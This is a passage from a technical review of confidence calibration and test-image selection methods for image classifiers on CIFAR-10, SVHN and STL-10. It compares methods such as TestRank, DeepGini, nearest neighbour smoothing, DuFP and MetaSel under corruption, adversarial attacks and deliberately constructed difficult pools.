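The AUROC term in AUGRC measures the loss from poor ranking. The other term, ½ × (1 − accuracy)², remains even if every failure has lower confidence than every correct prediction. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets. But *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC must put two scores from the same classifier in the same order as AUROC, because their accuracy is equal.

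### Confidence on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell and calibration error grew as severity increased.

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number, T, before the softmax. For scores of 5, 2 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.77. The predicted class stays the same. Engineers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on held-out images from the original data. Ovadia and colleagues found that this worked well for mild corruption, but calibration error rose significantly as the corruption became stronger. Fitting T to clean images doesn't account for the additional mistakes the network makes on damaged ones.

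Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks improved accuracy and calibration under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the standard one, so the benefit did not come simply from having more parameters.

Jaeger and colleagues give figures for the VGG-13 classifier, using plain confidence. The last column is calculated from their results by adding the calibration error to the accuracy, which is correct if the network is overconfident in every bin.

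| Test images | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 93.7% | 3 points | 97% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, all severities | 72.8% | 86.5% | 16 points | 89% |
| Correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and SVHN digits | 24.6% | 95.8% | 57 points | 82% |

On corrupted images, accuracy fell by more than 21 points but average confidence fell by only about eight, so average confidence is a poor way to estimate accuracy on shifted images. The chance that a wrong prediction had higher confidence than a correct one also rose from about 6% to 13.5%.

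A confidence threshold chosen on clean images will accept too many wrong predictions on corrupted ones. Jaeger and colleagues used ConfidNet scores to set thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier so that at most 15% of accepted predictions would be wrong. The error rate stayed within that limit on the original test images but began to exceed it on corrupted ones.

### SVHN digits shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier

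A network trained on CIFAR-10 classifies every image as one of ten classes, such as airplane or frog, even if the image shows a house number. Ideally, its confidence for a house number would be close to 0.1, the lowest possible value with ten classes.

The digits in the benchmark did not come close to that. The test contained about 8,500 CIFAR-10 images that the VGG-13 had classified correctly and 26,032 SVHN digits. Average confidence over all of them was 82%, so if the CIFAR-10 images averaged nearly 100%, the digits averaged about 76%. The network was badly calibrated on this test, but its confidence still separated the two groups well. The AUROC was 95.8%, which means that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image from the test had higher confidence than a randomly chosen digit about 96% of the time.

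The AURC for this test is high, at about 43%, mainly because the test includes so many digits. With 24.6% of predictions correct, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 41%, because the average includes groups that contain most of the digits.

Digits are also an easy case because they look so different from CIFAR-10's photographs. With entropy as the score, AUROC was 96.4% for SVHN digits but 92.0% for CIFAR-100 objects. Ranking images by the highest class score before the softmax raised AUROC for spotting digits from 95.8% to 97.6%, but lowered AUROC for spotting mistakes on the original test images from 93.7% to 92.6%.

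One way around this is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to two-score systems and to test sets that mix known and new classes. Its version uses the best pair of thresholds for each share of accepted images, so it gives an optimistic limit on what a system could achieve.

### Confidence under attack

Sournac and colleagues report selective classification results for their adversarially trained networks on original, corrupted and attacked CIFAR images. The table shows the results for a WRN-34-10 trained with standard adversarial training and ordinary flips and crops.

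| CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 86.8% | 2.8% |
| Corrupted | 76.1% | 85.1% | 5.6% |
| Attacked | 51.6% | 97.5% | 12.3% |

AUGRC is worst under attack, although the ranking of failures, measured by AUROC, is best there. By Traub and colleagues' formula, a 48.4% error rate would give ½ × 0.484² = 0.117, or 11.7 of the 12.3 points, even with a perfect ranking, so nearly all of the AUGRC comes from the number of failures. AUROC is probably high because many successful attacks push an image only just across the border between two classes, where confidence is low.

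Confidence scores can have a high AUROC even when a model is very confident in some of its wrong predictions. Sournac and colleagues also found that, after training with AugMix, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images at a failure rate of 5%, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed more than 50%.

Adversarial training also worsens AUGRC on ordinary images. Gogulapati's ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 92.3% on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Combined with its accuracy, this gives an AUGRC of about 0.8%, compared with 2.8% for the adversarially trained WRN-34-10 in the table. Sournac and colleagues reduced this effect by training the network to output an amount of evidence for each class and to keep those amounts steady under attack. With ordinary flips and crops, their method raised accuracy on the original images to 88.2% and cut AUGRC to 2.2%. On attacked images,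 accuracy rose to 55.4% and AUGRC fell to 10.7%.

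## Do a model's past errors show where its next ones will be?

A model's past errors show where its next ones will be if they share a cause, such as too few training images of one class. On an accurate model with balanced training data, past errors add little information beyond the model's own confidence. The main evidence comes from TestRank, a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2021 for finding failures among unlabelled images. They tested it mostly on weak networks and gave it thousands of labelled images to learn from. Later studies found that simpler methods often do as well or better.

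### Near-boundary and remote failures

A near-boundary failure is an image the model got wrong with low confidence, and a remote failure is one it got wrong with high confidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the causes of remote failures include too little training data and a network too small for the task.

A score such as DeepGini ranks remote failures low and uses labels on uncertain images that the model got right. The first version of the TestRank paper gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that made most of its errors with high confidence. In most cases, Li and colleagues could not use confidence to separate these errors from correct predictions.

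An overconfident network can still be less confident on the images it gets wrong than on those it gets right, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for Gogulapati's ResNet-18, which made 60% of its errors on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. Only the order of the confidence values matters for choosing images to label, so a histogram of them can make the problem look worse than it is.

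TestRank compares images with each other to find failures of both kinds. It assumes that a model tends to treat similar images alike, so if the model misclassified most of the labelled images that resemble a new one, it will probably misclassify the new one too, even with high confidence.

### How TestRank works

TestRank needs a set of labelled images that the model has already classified. Each one gets a mark of 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 8,000 images had such marks and 31,000 had no labels. The method then takes five steps:

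1. **Features.** A separate network turns every image, labelled or not, into a list of numbers. It learns to do so with BYOL, a self-supervised method, which means that it needs no labels. BYOL trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture.
2. **Graph.** Each image becomes a node, linked to the 100 images with the most similar features. The weight of a link is one divided by the distance between the two images' features, so halving the distance doubles the weight.
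3. **Graph neural network.** This network mixes each image's features with those of its neighbours and learns to predict the marks of the labelled images.
4. **Combination.** A small ordinary network takes what the graph network has computed for an image, together with the tested model's ten class scores for it before the softmax. It learns from the same marks and outputs a probability of failure.
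5. **Ranking.** Testers label the images with the highest probabilities first, until the labelling budget runs out.

In the graph neural network, each layer replaces an image's features hᵢ with

new hᵢ = σ( Σⱼ [Aᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ)] × hⱼ Θ )

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between images i and j, and each image has a link of weight 1 to itself. dᵢ is the sum of image i's link weights and keeps well-connected images from dominating. Θ holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function. With two layers, an image receives information from its neighbours and from their neighbours. If the network gives a labelled image a failure probability h, the training penalty is −log h when the model was wrong and −log(1 − h) when it was right.

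Comparing every image with every other one is slow, so TestRank leaves out links between two unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10, this cuts the comparisons from 39,000 × 39,000 to 8,000 × 39,000, about a fifth as many. Using all the links raised the main score by only 1 point on average.

The separate feature network matters much more. When Li and colleagues used the tested model's own internal features instead, the score fell on all six CIFAR-10 and STL-10 models, by 9.3 points on average. (The paper gives 6.23 points, which divides the same total by nine, although the experiment left out the three SVHN models.) On two of the three STL-10 models, TestRank then did worse than DeepGini. A weak classifier's features are a poor guide to which images are alike. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* that methods relying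 on a network's internal layers can do worse than random choice if the tester picks an unsuitable layer.

### Measuring how many failures a method finds

Earlier studies scored a method by the share of all failures it found. If a model fails on 2,000 of the 10,000 unlabelled images in a pool and the budget is 100 labels, even a perfect method finds only 100 failures, so every score falls between 0% and 5%.

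Li and colleagues therefore proposed test relative coverage (TRC):

TRC = failures found / min(budget, total failures)

The perfect method now scores 100 / 100 = 100%. A method that finds 60 failures scores 60%, and random choice finds 20 on average, for a score of 20%. With a budget of 4,000 labels, no method can find more than 2,000 failures, so one that finds 1,500 scores 75%.

TRC usually falls at first as the budget grows, because a good method picks the most likely failures first. It starts to rise once the budget exceeds the total number of failures, because the denominator then stays fixed while the method keeps finding more failures. ATRC is the average TRC over budgets up to that point.

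ATRC gives the most weight to the first few images in the queue, since they count in every budget. In the example, if the average covers every budget from 1 to 2,000 labels, a failure in first place adds 0.41 points and one in 1,000th place adds 0.035. ATRC also includes very large budgets, up to about 9,300 labels for the first CIFAR-10 model, which is far more than most testers would buy.

### Results on the weak ResNets

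The table gives ATRC for the nine main models. Their data splits and held-out accuracies are in the comparison of held-out sets above. For each dataset, only model A had balanced training images. "Past errors alone" is TestRank without the model's class scores.

| Dataset and network | Model | Random choice | DeepGini | Past errors alone | TestRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | A | 30.2% | 67.5% | 51.4% | 76.6% |
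| | B | 34.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 87.9% |
| | C | 34.3% | 71.2% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet | A | 10.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 66.1% |
| | B | 11.9% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| | C | 23.4% | 81.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| STL-10, ResNet-34 | A | 39.3% | 69.7% | 60.1% | 79.0% |
| | B | 42.6% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| | C | 46.1% | 73.3% | 79.6% | 88.7% |

TestRank scores highest on all nine models. DeepGini is the best of the existing methods on every model, ahead of three others that the table omits. Using past errors alone always beats random choice, but it beats DeepGini only on the three C models.

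Combining confidence with past errors often scores far higher than using either alone. On CIFAR-10 model B, DeepGini reaches 67.8% and past errors alone 58.9%, while TestRank reaches 87.9%. This fits the idea that confidence and past errors reveal different failures, but the gain may also come from the class scores. DeepGini uses only how spread out the class probabilities are, while TestRank's last network takes all ten class scores as input and can learn, for example, that this model is often wrong when it predicts "truck". None of the published comparisons trains that network on the class scores without the graph, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from similar images.

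### Similar accuracy, different failures

CIFAR-10 models A and C score 70.1% and 68.3% on the held-out images, and DeepGini finds their failures about equally well. However, predicting failures from past errors alone scores 51.4% on A and 75.3% on C. Many of C's failures fell in two classes with too few training images.

This makes failures easy to find. Suppose, for example, that two of the ten classes are under-trained and the model misclassifies 80% of their images but only 23% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 23%, or about 34%, like model C's. A tester who labelled only images resembling those two classes would find a failure 80% of the time. If the model instead failed on 30% of every class, this strategy would do no better than choosing images at random.

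The classifier assigns most images from an under-trained class to other classes, so its predictions do not identify them. The BYOL features can, because the network that produces them was not trained on the unbalanced labels. In the graph, a truck that the classifier confidently labels an automobile is still near other trucks, most of which are marked 1.

Spotting a fault takes much less work than finding all the failures it causes. With 8,000 labelled images, or about 800 per class, a simple count of errors by class would reveal a class with an 80% failure rate. After that, the tester would learn little about what is wrong with the model from another thousand misclassified trucks, although they are useful as training images for repairing it. TRC counts every failure equally, so a method can raise its score by finding more failures from the same fault.

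Li and colleagues acknowledge that TestRank assumes the labelled images cover the kinds of image in the pool. If the labelled set is badly one-sided, the failures TestRank finds will lack variety, so the researchers advise filling the gaps before using it.

### More accurate models

A ResNet-18 trained fully in the usual way classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, so a model at 70% is a poor stand-in for one a company would use. The appendix to the TestRank paper adds ShuffleNet and MobileNet models, most of which are more accurate. The next table shows TestRank's gain over DeepGini, in ATRC points, on the balanced A models and the unbalanced C models.

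| Dataset | Network | Accuracy of A | Gain on A | Accuracy of C | Gain on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 70.1% | +9.1 | 68.3% | +14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 83.1% | +2.4 | 75.6% | +9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 79.5% | +2.0 | 72.9% | +7.8 |
| SVHN | Wide-ResNet | 94.2% | +2.6 | 81.6% | +13.6 |
| SVHN | ShuffleNet | 96.9% | +0.6 | 95.7% | +9.4 |
| SVHN | MobileNet | 96.6% | −0.6 | 94.1% | +12.4 |
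| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 54.8% | +9.3 | 53.6% | +15.3 |
| STL-10 | ShuffleNet | 71.8% | +2.5 | 63.4% | +18.1 |
| STL-10 | MobileNet | 62.8% | +4.6 | 60.6% | +16.5 |

The gain on balanced models shrinks as accuracy rises. It averages 3.6 points over the nine A models and disappears on the two most accurate ones. On SVHN's MobileNet A, TestRank scores 61.9% and DeepGini 62.6%, a difference so small that it could be chance.

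On the C models the average gain is 13 points, and it stays large even when the model is accurate. On SVHN, ShuffleNet C labels 95.7% of the held-out digits correctly, only 1.2 points less than ShuffleNet A, yet TestRank beats DeepGini by 9.4 points on the C model. How much past errors help therefore depends more on whether the failures cluster than on how many there are.

Accurate models also produce fewer failures to learn from. MobileNet A fails on about 7% of the SVHN pool, so its 10,000 labelled digits should include roughly 700 failures. Among 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet with 95% accuracy would give TestRank about 400 failures, and one with 99% accuracy would give it about 80, spread over ten classes. Nobody has shown that the method works with so few failures.

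### What the labels and the computing cost

TestRank used 8,000 labelled images on CIFAR-10, 10,000 on SVHN and 1,500 on STL-10, while DeepGini needs none. The ATRC scores don't reflect this difference because they are based only on the images labelled afterwards.

A team that starts without labels might find more failures with DeepGini than with TestRank. Suppose it labels 8,000 random images for CIFAR-10 model A, which would reveal about 2,400 failures, and then 1,000 more that TestRank picks. Even if all 1,000 were failures, the team would have found 3,400 with 9,000 labels, or 38%. DeepGini's ATRC of 67.5% suggests that well over 38% of its first 9,000 picks would be failures. TestRank makes more sense for a team that already has the labels, for instance from measuring the model's accuracy.

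Ranking the images took 747 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 9 for DeepGini. The times were 1,020 and 18 seconds on SVHN, and 142 and 6 on STL-10. Li and colleagues attribute the longer times to calculating distances for the graph, which they see as an obstacle on large datasets. On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, though, twelve minutes of computing costs less than having thousands of images labelled by hand.

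### Later comparisons

The closest independent check comes from Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*. They ran TestRank's official code on the same kinds of network, with the same splits and nearly identical accuracies, and added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They compared it with their own method, nearest neighbour smoothing, which replaces the model's class probabilities for an image with

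smoothed p = ½ × (the image's own p) + ½ × (average p of its ten most similar images)

and then applies an ordinary confidence score. One of their examples is a horse that a ResNet-18 calls a bird with 99% confidence, although it classifies the horse's five nearest neighbours correctly with 99% or more. Smoothing with those neighbours would lower the confidence in "bird" to about 50%, which moves the picture towards the front of the queue. The method can thus find some remote failures without knowing any past errors.

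Bao and colleagues mainly report the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), a measure from ordinary software testing. With n images, of which m are failures at positions r₁ to rₘ in the queue,

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + rₘ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

A random order gives about 50%. A perfect order gives 1 − m/(2n), where m is the number of images the model fails on and n is the total number of images. For a model that fails on 30.2% of the images, this is 84.9%. The smoothing columns below use plain confidence as the score.

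| Model | Perfect order | DeepGini | TestRank | Smoothing with the model's own features | Smoothing with BYOL features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 A | 84.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 82.9% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 82.9% | 69.7% | 74.3% | 70.5% | 75.0% |
| SVHN A | 94.9% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| SVHN B | 94.1% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
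| SVHN C | 88.3% | 82.0% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 81.8% |
| STL-10 A | 80.4% | 66.0% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| STL-10 B | 78.7% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
| STL-10 C | 77.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 62.2% | 67.5% |

TestRank beats DeepGini on eight of these nine models, so its advantage over plain confidence extends beyond the original study. The exception is again an accurate, balanced model, SVHN A. But on every model except STL-10 C, smoothing with at least one of the two kinds of features beats TestRank, without the extra labels that TestRank uses.

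Bao and colleagues count 12 wins for smoothing and three for TestRank across 15 models. This count favours smoothing, because it takes the best of eight versions for each model, and a tester would not know in advance which to use. One version combines plain confidence with features from a separate network, which is BYOL for CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images) for the other two datasets. It beats TestRank on 11 of the 15. Three of its four losses are on C models, where past errors should help most. If a model gets a whole class wrong with confidence, its predictions for neighbouring images are wrong too, so smoothing cannot detect the errors, but marks from labelled images can.

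APFD also converts to AUROC. If p is the failure rate,

AUROC = 1 − (perfect APFD − APFD) / (1 − p)

On CIFAR-10 A, APFD is 80% for DeepGini, 85% for TestRank and 89% for smoothing with BYOL features. APFD covers the whole queue, but small budgets matter more in practice. At budgets below the number of failures, Bao and colleagues found that smoothing had a clearly higher TRC than TestRank on SVHN and about the same TRC on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

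In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) tested networks that had been fine-tuned on corrupted images, including a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They compared ten existing methods at budgets of 1% to 10% of the test images. TestRank was the best existing method in one of the 92 combinations of dataset, corruption and budget, and that one was on MNIST. The count does not show how far behind TestRank was in the other 91. TestRank took 92 seconds to rank the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2 seconds for DeepGini.

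Meta-model outperformed existing methods in 43 cases. It retrains the network five times from different starting weights, counts how many copies disagree with the tested model about an image, and fits a small classifier to that count and the tested model's uncertainty. The method uses the fact that retrained networks differ on a large share of their failures.

MetaSel, the study's own method, also learns from labelled images which ones the model gets wrong. Its main inputs are the class scores of the fine-tuned and original networks and the difference between them. It matched or beat all ten existing methods in every case. With a budget of 1%, it closed on average 30% of the gap between the best existing method and a perfect TRC, which would raise a TRC of 70% to 79%. Learning from past errors can therefore still help, but in these tests it worked better when it compared two versions of a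 network than when it used TestRank's graph of similar images. The tester needs the original network to use MetaSel.

The newest work, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from TestRank's), still separates failures near a class boundary from failures far from the training data, but it does not use past errors. Its method, DuFP, measures how densely the training images of each class surround a new image in the network's feature space. An image gets a high ambiguity score if a rival class is nearly as probable there as the predicted one, and a high atypicality score if few training images of the predicted class lie nearby. DuFP rescales the two scores and adds them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

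DuFP was compared with 23 existing methods, but not TestRank, on networks including a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with 80.3% accuracy and an SVHN network with 95.4%. The table gives APFD on clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 77.1% | 88.7% |
| DeepGini | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Entropy | 77.8% | 88.7% |
| DuFP | 78.8% | 90.9% |
| Perfect order | 90.2% | 97.7% |

Most of the more elaborate methods ranked no better than the plain confidence scores on average over 18 test settings. DuFP ranked better, but on these two datasets it gained only one to two points over them. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* found that in most settings DuFP did best with most of the weight on ambiguity and a little on atypicality, and that it did worse when either was removed.

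## Which ways of choosing test images still work on shifted data?

On images with noise, blur or similar damage, selecting by the model's uncertainty still finds failures much faster than selecting at random, and newer methods improve on it by a few points. On attacked images, or in pools with many confident mistakes, selecting by uncertainty can be little better than selecting at random. Neuron coverage, an early and influential alternative, is unreliable even on ordinary test images. Random selection works best when the goal is to estimate accuracy rather than find failures.

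### The main families of methods

Uncertainty methods choose the images on which the model's class probabilities are most spread out. Plain confidence and DeepGini belong to this family.

Neuron coverage adapts an idea from software testing, where testers check how much of a program's code their tests run. A neuron is a unit in a network, and a test set covers it if at least one image pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Testers choose images that together cover as many neurons as possible.

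Surprise methods choose images whose signals inside the network are unusual compared with those of the training images. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides an image's distance from the nearest training image of its predicted class by a distance to other classes. A high score means the image is far from its predicted class. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how probable the signals are, given the training images.

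Diversity methods choose images that differ from one another, usually by comparing their features from a separate pretrained network. Clustering methods sort the images into groups and pick from each. For example, multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization (MCP) groups images by their two most probable classes and takes the least certain ones from every group. Several methods combine these ideas.

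### The case against neuron coverage

A test can activate every neuron in a network and still miss unusual behaviour, as *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) found. *DeepXplore* (2017) had introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate above a threshold chosen by the tester, and argued that it measures a test's thoroughness far better than code coverage does. All 10,000 MNIST test digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, suggesting that much of the networks' behaviour was untested. But the 2019 paper cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%. The two coverage results may differ largely because of the threshold.

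Researchers then proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) splits the range of each neuron's output over the training images into k sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. Other measures count outputs outside that range, or neurons that are among the most active in their layer for at least one test image. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a limited correlation between such measures and a network's robustness.

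Coverage also does poorly as a way of picking images. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods, and their tables imply that, among 125 inputs selected in classification tests, neuron coverage found 8.6 failures on average, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) found 13.5, and random choice found 15.6.

The DuFP study by Li and colleagues ranked images by how many neurons each one activates. They scored the order by APFD, which is about 50% for a random order and higher when failures come early. On clean images, the scores were 67.0% for SVHN, 46.2% for CIFAR-10 and 31.9% for Fashion-MNIST. Images that activated more neurons therefore tended to fail more often on SVHN but less often on the other two datasets, and a tester without labels would not know which pattern applied.

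Coverage has this weakness because it does not measure whether the activated neurons support the correct class. An image of a truck in an odd pose may activate rarely used neurons and still be classified correctly, while an image of a cat misclassified as a dog may activate the same neurons as an ordinary dog image.

Zhang and colleagues also tested networks that predict a car's steering angle. Most uncertainty methods cannot be used on these networks because they do not output class probabilities. Neuron coverage found more failures than random choice did, with an average of 66 compared with 38.

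### Corrupted and attacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images

Li and colleagues also tested DuFP, which combines closeness to a rival class with distance from the training images, on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and of SVHN with a VGG-16. They made the corrupted images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's programs. Each attacked set is half original images and half images altered by one of five attacks. The table gives APFD.

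| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, corrupted | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 70.1% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 50.3% |
| Nearest neighbour smoothing | 70.2% | 54.4% | 87.6% | 53.4% |
| PRIMA | 66.4% | 56.4% | 82.1% | 58.6% |
| Neuron coverage | 48.2% | 54.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Surprise (LSA) | 49.9% | 51.2% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| DuFP | 72.5% | 55.6% | 90.0% | 65.8% |

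PRIMA makes many altered copies of both the image and the network, and learns which patterns of changed answers go with failures.

Corruption lowered DeepGini's score on SVHN only a little, from 88.7% on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the score fell seven points, though some of that drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect ranking of the images scores lower when the pool contains more failures. DuFP scored a little over two points higher than DeepGini on both corrupted sets.

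DuFP ranked first against 22 other methods in 14 of 18 settings, which covered six datasets in clean, corrupted and attacked versions, and second in the other four. The table includes two of those four: PRIMA narrowly won on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and neuron coverage won on attacked SVHN digits. Li and colleagues suggest that attacks happen to activate rare internal states, which coverage detects.

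Even a perfect order scores well below 100% on the attacked sets. If every attacked image is a failure, about 60% of the CIFAR-10 set fails and the best possible score is about 70%. The best possible score on SVHN is about 74%, which neuron coverage nearly reached. DeepGini did no better than a random order on either set.

In earlier work, Ma and colleagues had more promising results for uncertainty scores under attack. The scores separated correctly classified real images from failures, and did so more easily when the failures came from attacks. But they were poor at separating successful attacks from half-finished ones that the model still classified correctly. The kind of attack probably matters too, since one that continues after the predicted class has changed can produce a very confident mistake.

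The poor surprise scores come from a method that doesn't simply put the most surprising images first. Li and colleagues divided the range of surprise values into sections and chose images to cover as many sections as possible, which brings in unsurprising images as well.

### Pools built to defeat confidence

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to make test selection methods fail. They used two networks for each of five datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs. The networks included a ResNet-20 for SVHN (95.9% accuracy), a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 (87.4%), and a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-100.

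They built two kinds of difficult image with a genetic algorithm. It starts from a test image, makes 200 copies with altered contrast, brightness, blur or noise, recombines the most promising ones and repeats this up to 200 times. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it stops when it reaches one of these targets:

- **Uncertain but correct:** the predicted class is right, its probability is at most 0.5, and its lead over the second class is at most 0.01.
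- **Confident but wrong:** the predicted class is wrong and its probability is above 0.95, which makes the image a remote failure.

The team then added enough of these images to equal 10% of the original test set, and the labeling budget was the same number. For CIFAR-10, that meant 1,000 new images and 1,000 labels. The table shows test relative coverage (TRC), the failures found as a share of the most that the budget allowed, averaged over all ten networks. The losses are relative to the score on the original images.

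| Method | Original images | With uncertain but correct images | Loss | With confident but wrong images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14% | 13% | 6% | 18% | none |
| Plain confidence | 70% | 9% | 87% | 45% | 36% |
| DeepGini | 69% | 14% | 79% | 45% | 35% |
| ATS | 67% | 39% | 41% | 44% | 35% |
| Dropout | 64% | 26% | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| DSA | 61% | 16% | 73% | 18% | 71% |
| PRIMA | 55% | 30% | 45% | 26% | 52% |
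| MCP | 47% | 21% | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| TestRank | 25% | 19% | 25% | 30% | none |

ATS (adaptive test selection) selects images with varied patterns among their three highest class probabilities. Hu and colleagues report an average loss of 39.8% for the confident mistakes, but for these they use much higher original scores for MCP and TestRank than elsewhere in the paper. The last column uses the same original scores throughout.

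Correctly classified images with uncertain predictions harmed the methods most, because they fill the front of the queue and the budget runs out before the tester reaches the misclassified images. PRIMA and ATS were affected less than the other strong methods. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the constructed images often keep their class when PRIMA alters them, and because ATS does not select images by uncertainty alone.

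Confident mistakes lower the score partly because of how it is calculated. The SVHN ResNet-20 misclassified about 415 of the 10,000 original images, and DeepGini's score of 73% means it found about 303 of them. After 1,000 confident failures were added, its score was 30%, which again means about 300 failures, none of them among the added ones.

DSA's drop is harder to believe. On CIFAR-10 it scored 42% with the original images and 12% after the confident mistakes were added to the pool. An image's surprise depends on the training images, not on the rest of the pool, so adding images can only move others down the ranking. The new images were all mistakes, so selecting them should not have lowered the score. Something other than the images probably changed in that experiment.

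TestRank was erratic, finding 87% of the added failures for the SVHN ResNet-20 but only 1% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. Its average of 25% on the original images also conflicts with the results of Bao and colleagues, who found it ahead of DeepGini on eight of nine models. Hu and colleagues adapted the code to their own set-up, which may explain the difference.

The choice of images also affected the results of retraining. Hu and colleagues retrained each network on the images that a method had selected. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, retraining on DeepGini's selections raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the pool held only original images, and by 0.3 points when it included images that the network had misclassified with high confidence. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points when the pool included images that the network had classified correctly but with low confidence.

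These pools are a worst case. Gogulapati's ResNet-18, for example, made only eight errors in the more confident half of the CIFAR-10 test set. Still, the results show what would happen if a new source of images produced many confident mistakes.

### Models adapted to the damaged images

When engineers know what kind of image corruption to expect, they often fine-tune a network, meaning they continue training it on a smaller set of new images. *MetaSel*, by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, tested 68 fine-tuned networks under weak, medium and strong corruption (levels 2, 3 and 4). For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-20 on the 50,000 clean images and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 corrupted ones.

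The table shows MetaSel's gains on CIFAR-10 with medium corruption. Each gain is again the share of the gap between the best competing method's TRC and 100% that MetaSel closed.

| Corruption | Budget of 1% | Budget of 5% | Budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 17.6% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Colour saturation | 35.0% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| Spatter | 50.0% | 16.8% | 19.9% |
| JPEG compression | 16.7% | 36.9% | 32.4% |
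| Speckle noise | 19.0% | 11.3% | 8.7% |

A large percentage gain can come from a few extra images, because the gain is measured against the failures the best rival could still have found. With 100 labels, MetaSel would gain 17.6% if it found 86 failures and its best rival found 83. A 50% gain could mean finding 99 failures instead of 98.

Across the three strengths of corruption, MetaSel's average gain over the most frequent runner-up ranged from 28% to 56%. MetaSel was also steadier. Under medium corruption, its TRC at budgets of up to 10% never fell below 61%, while the TRC of Meta-model, the most frequent runner-up, dropped below 30% on some networks.

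This test is easier than it sounds because each network had already trained on images with the same kind of corruption as the test pool. The study also left out corruptions for which fine-tuning could not produce an accurate network, which on CIFAR-10 at medium strength were contrast and Gaussian noise. The results therefore provide little evidence about unexpected corruptions.

MetaSel compares versions of a network, and *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to ordinary training. Its method, NCIP, takes 30 versions of one network saved during training and measures how far each version's class probabilities for an image are from the final network's. If an earlier version gives 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog and the final network gives 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. NCIP ranks an image higher when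 these distances are large and the final network's two highest probabilities are close.

The networks included a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 95.5% accuracy. Over the first 500 images in the queue, NCIP scored 4.9% to 20.6% higher than competing methods on a measure of how early failures appear. NCIP needs no labels, but the developers must have kept the earlier versions.

### Fifteen methods and five kinds of shift

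The broadest comparison, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, covers 1,640 combinations of method, labelling budget and test setting. It used budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels and five kinds of shift: corruption, attacks, data from another source, data from a later period and a changed mix of classes.

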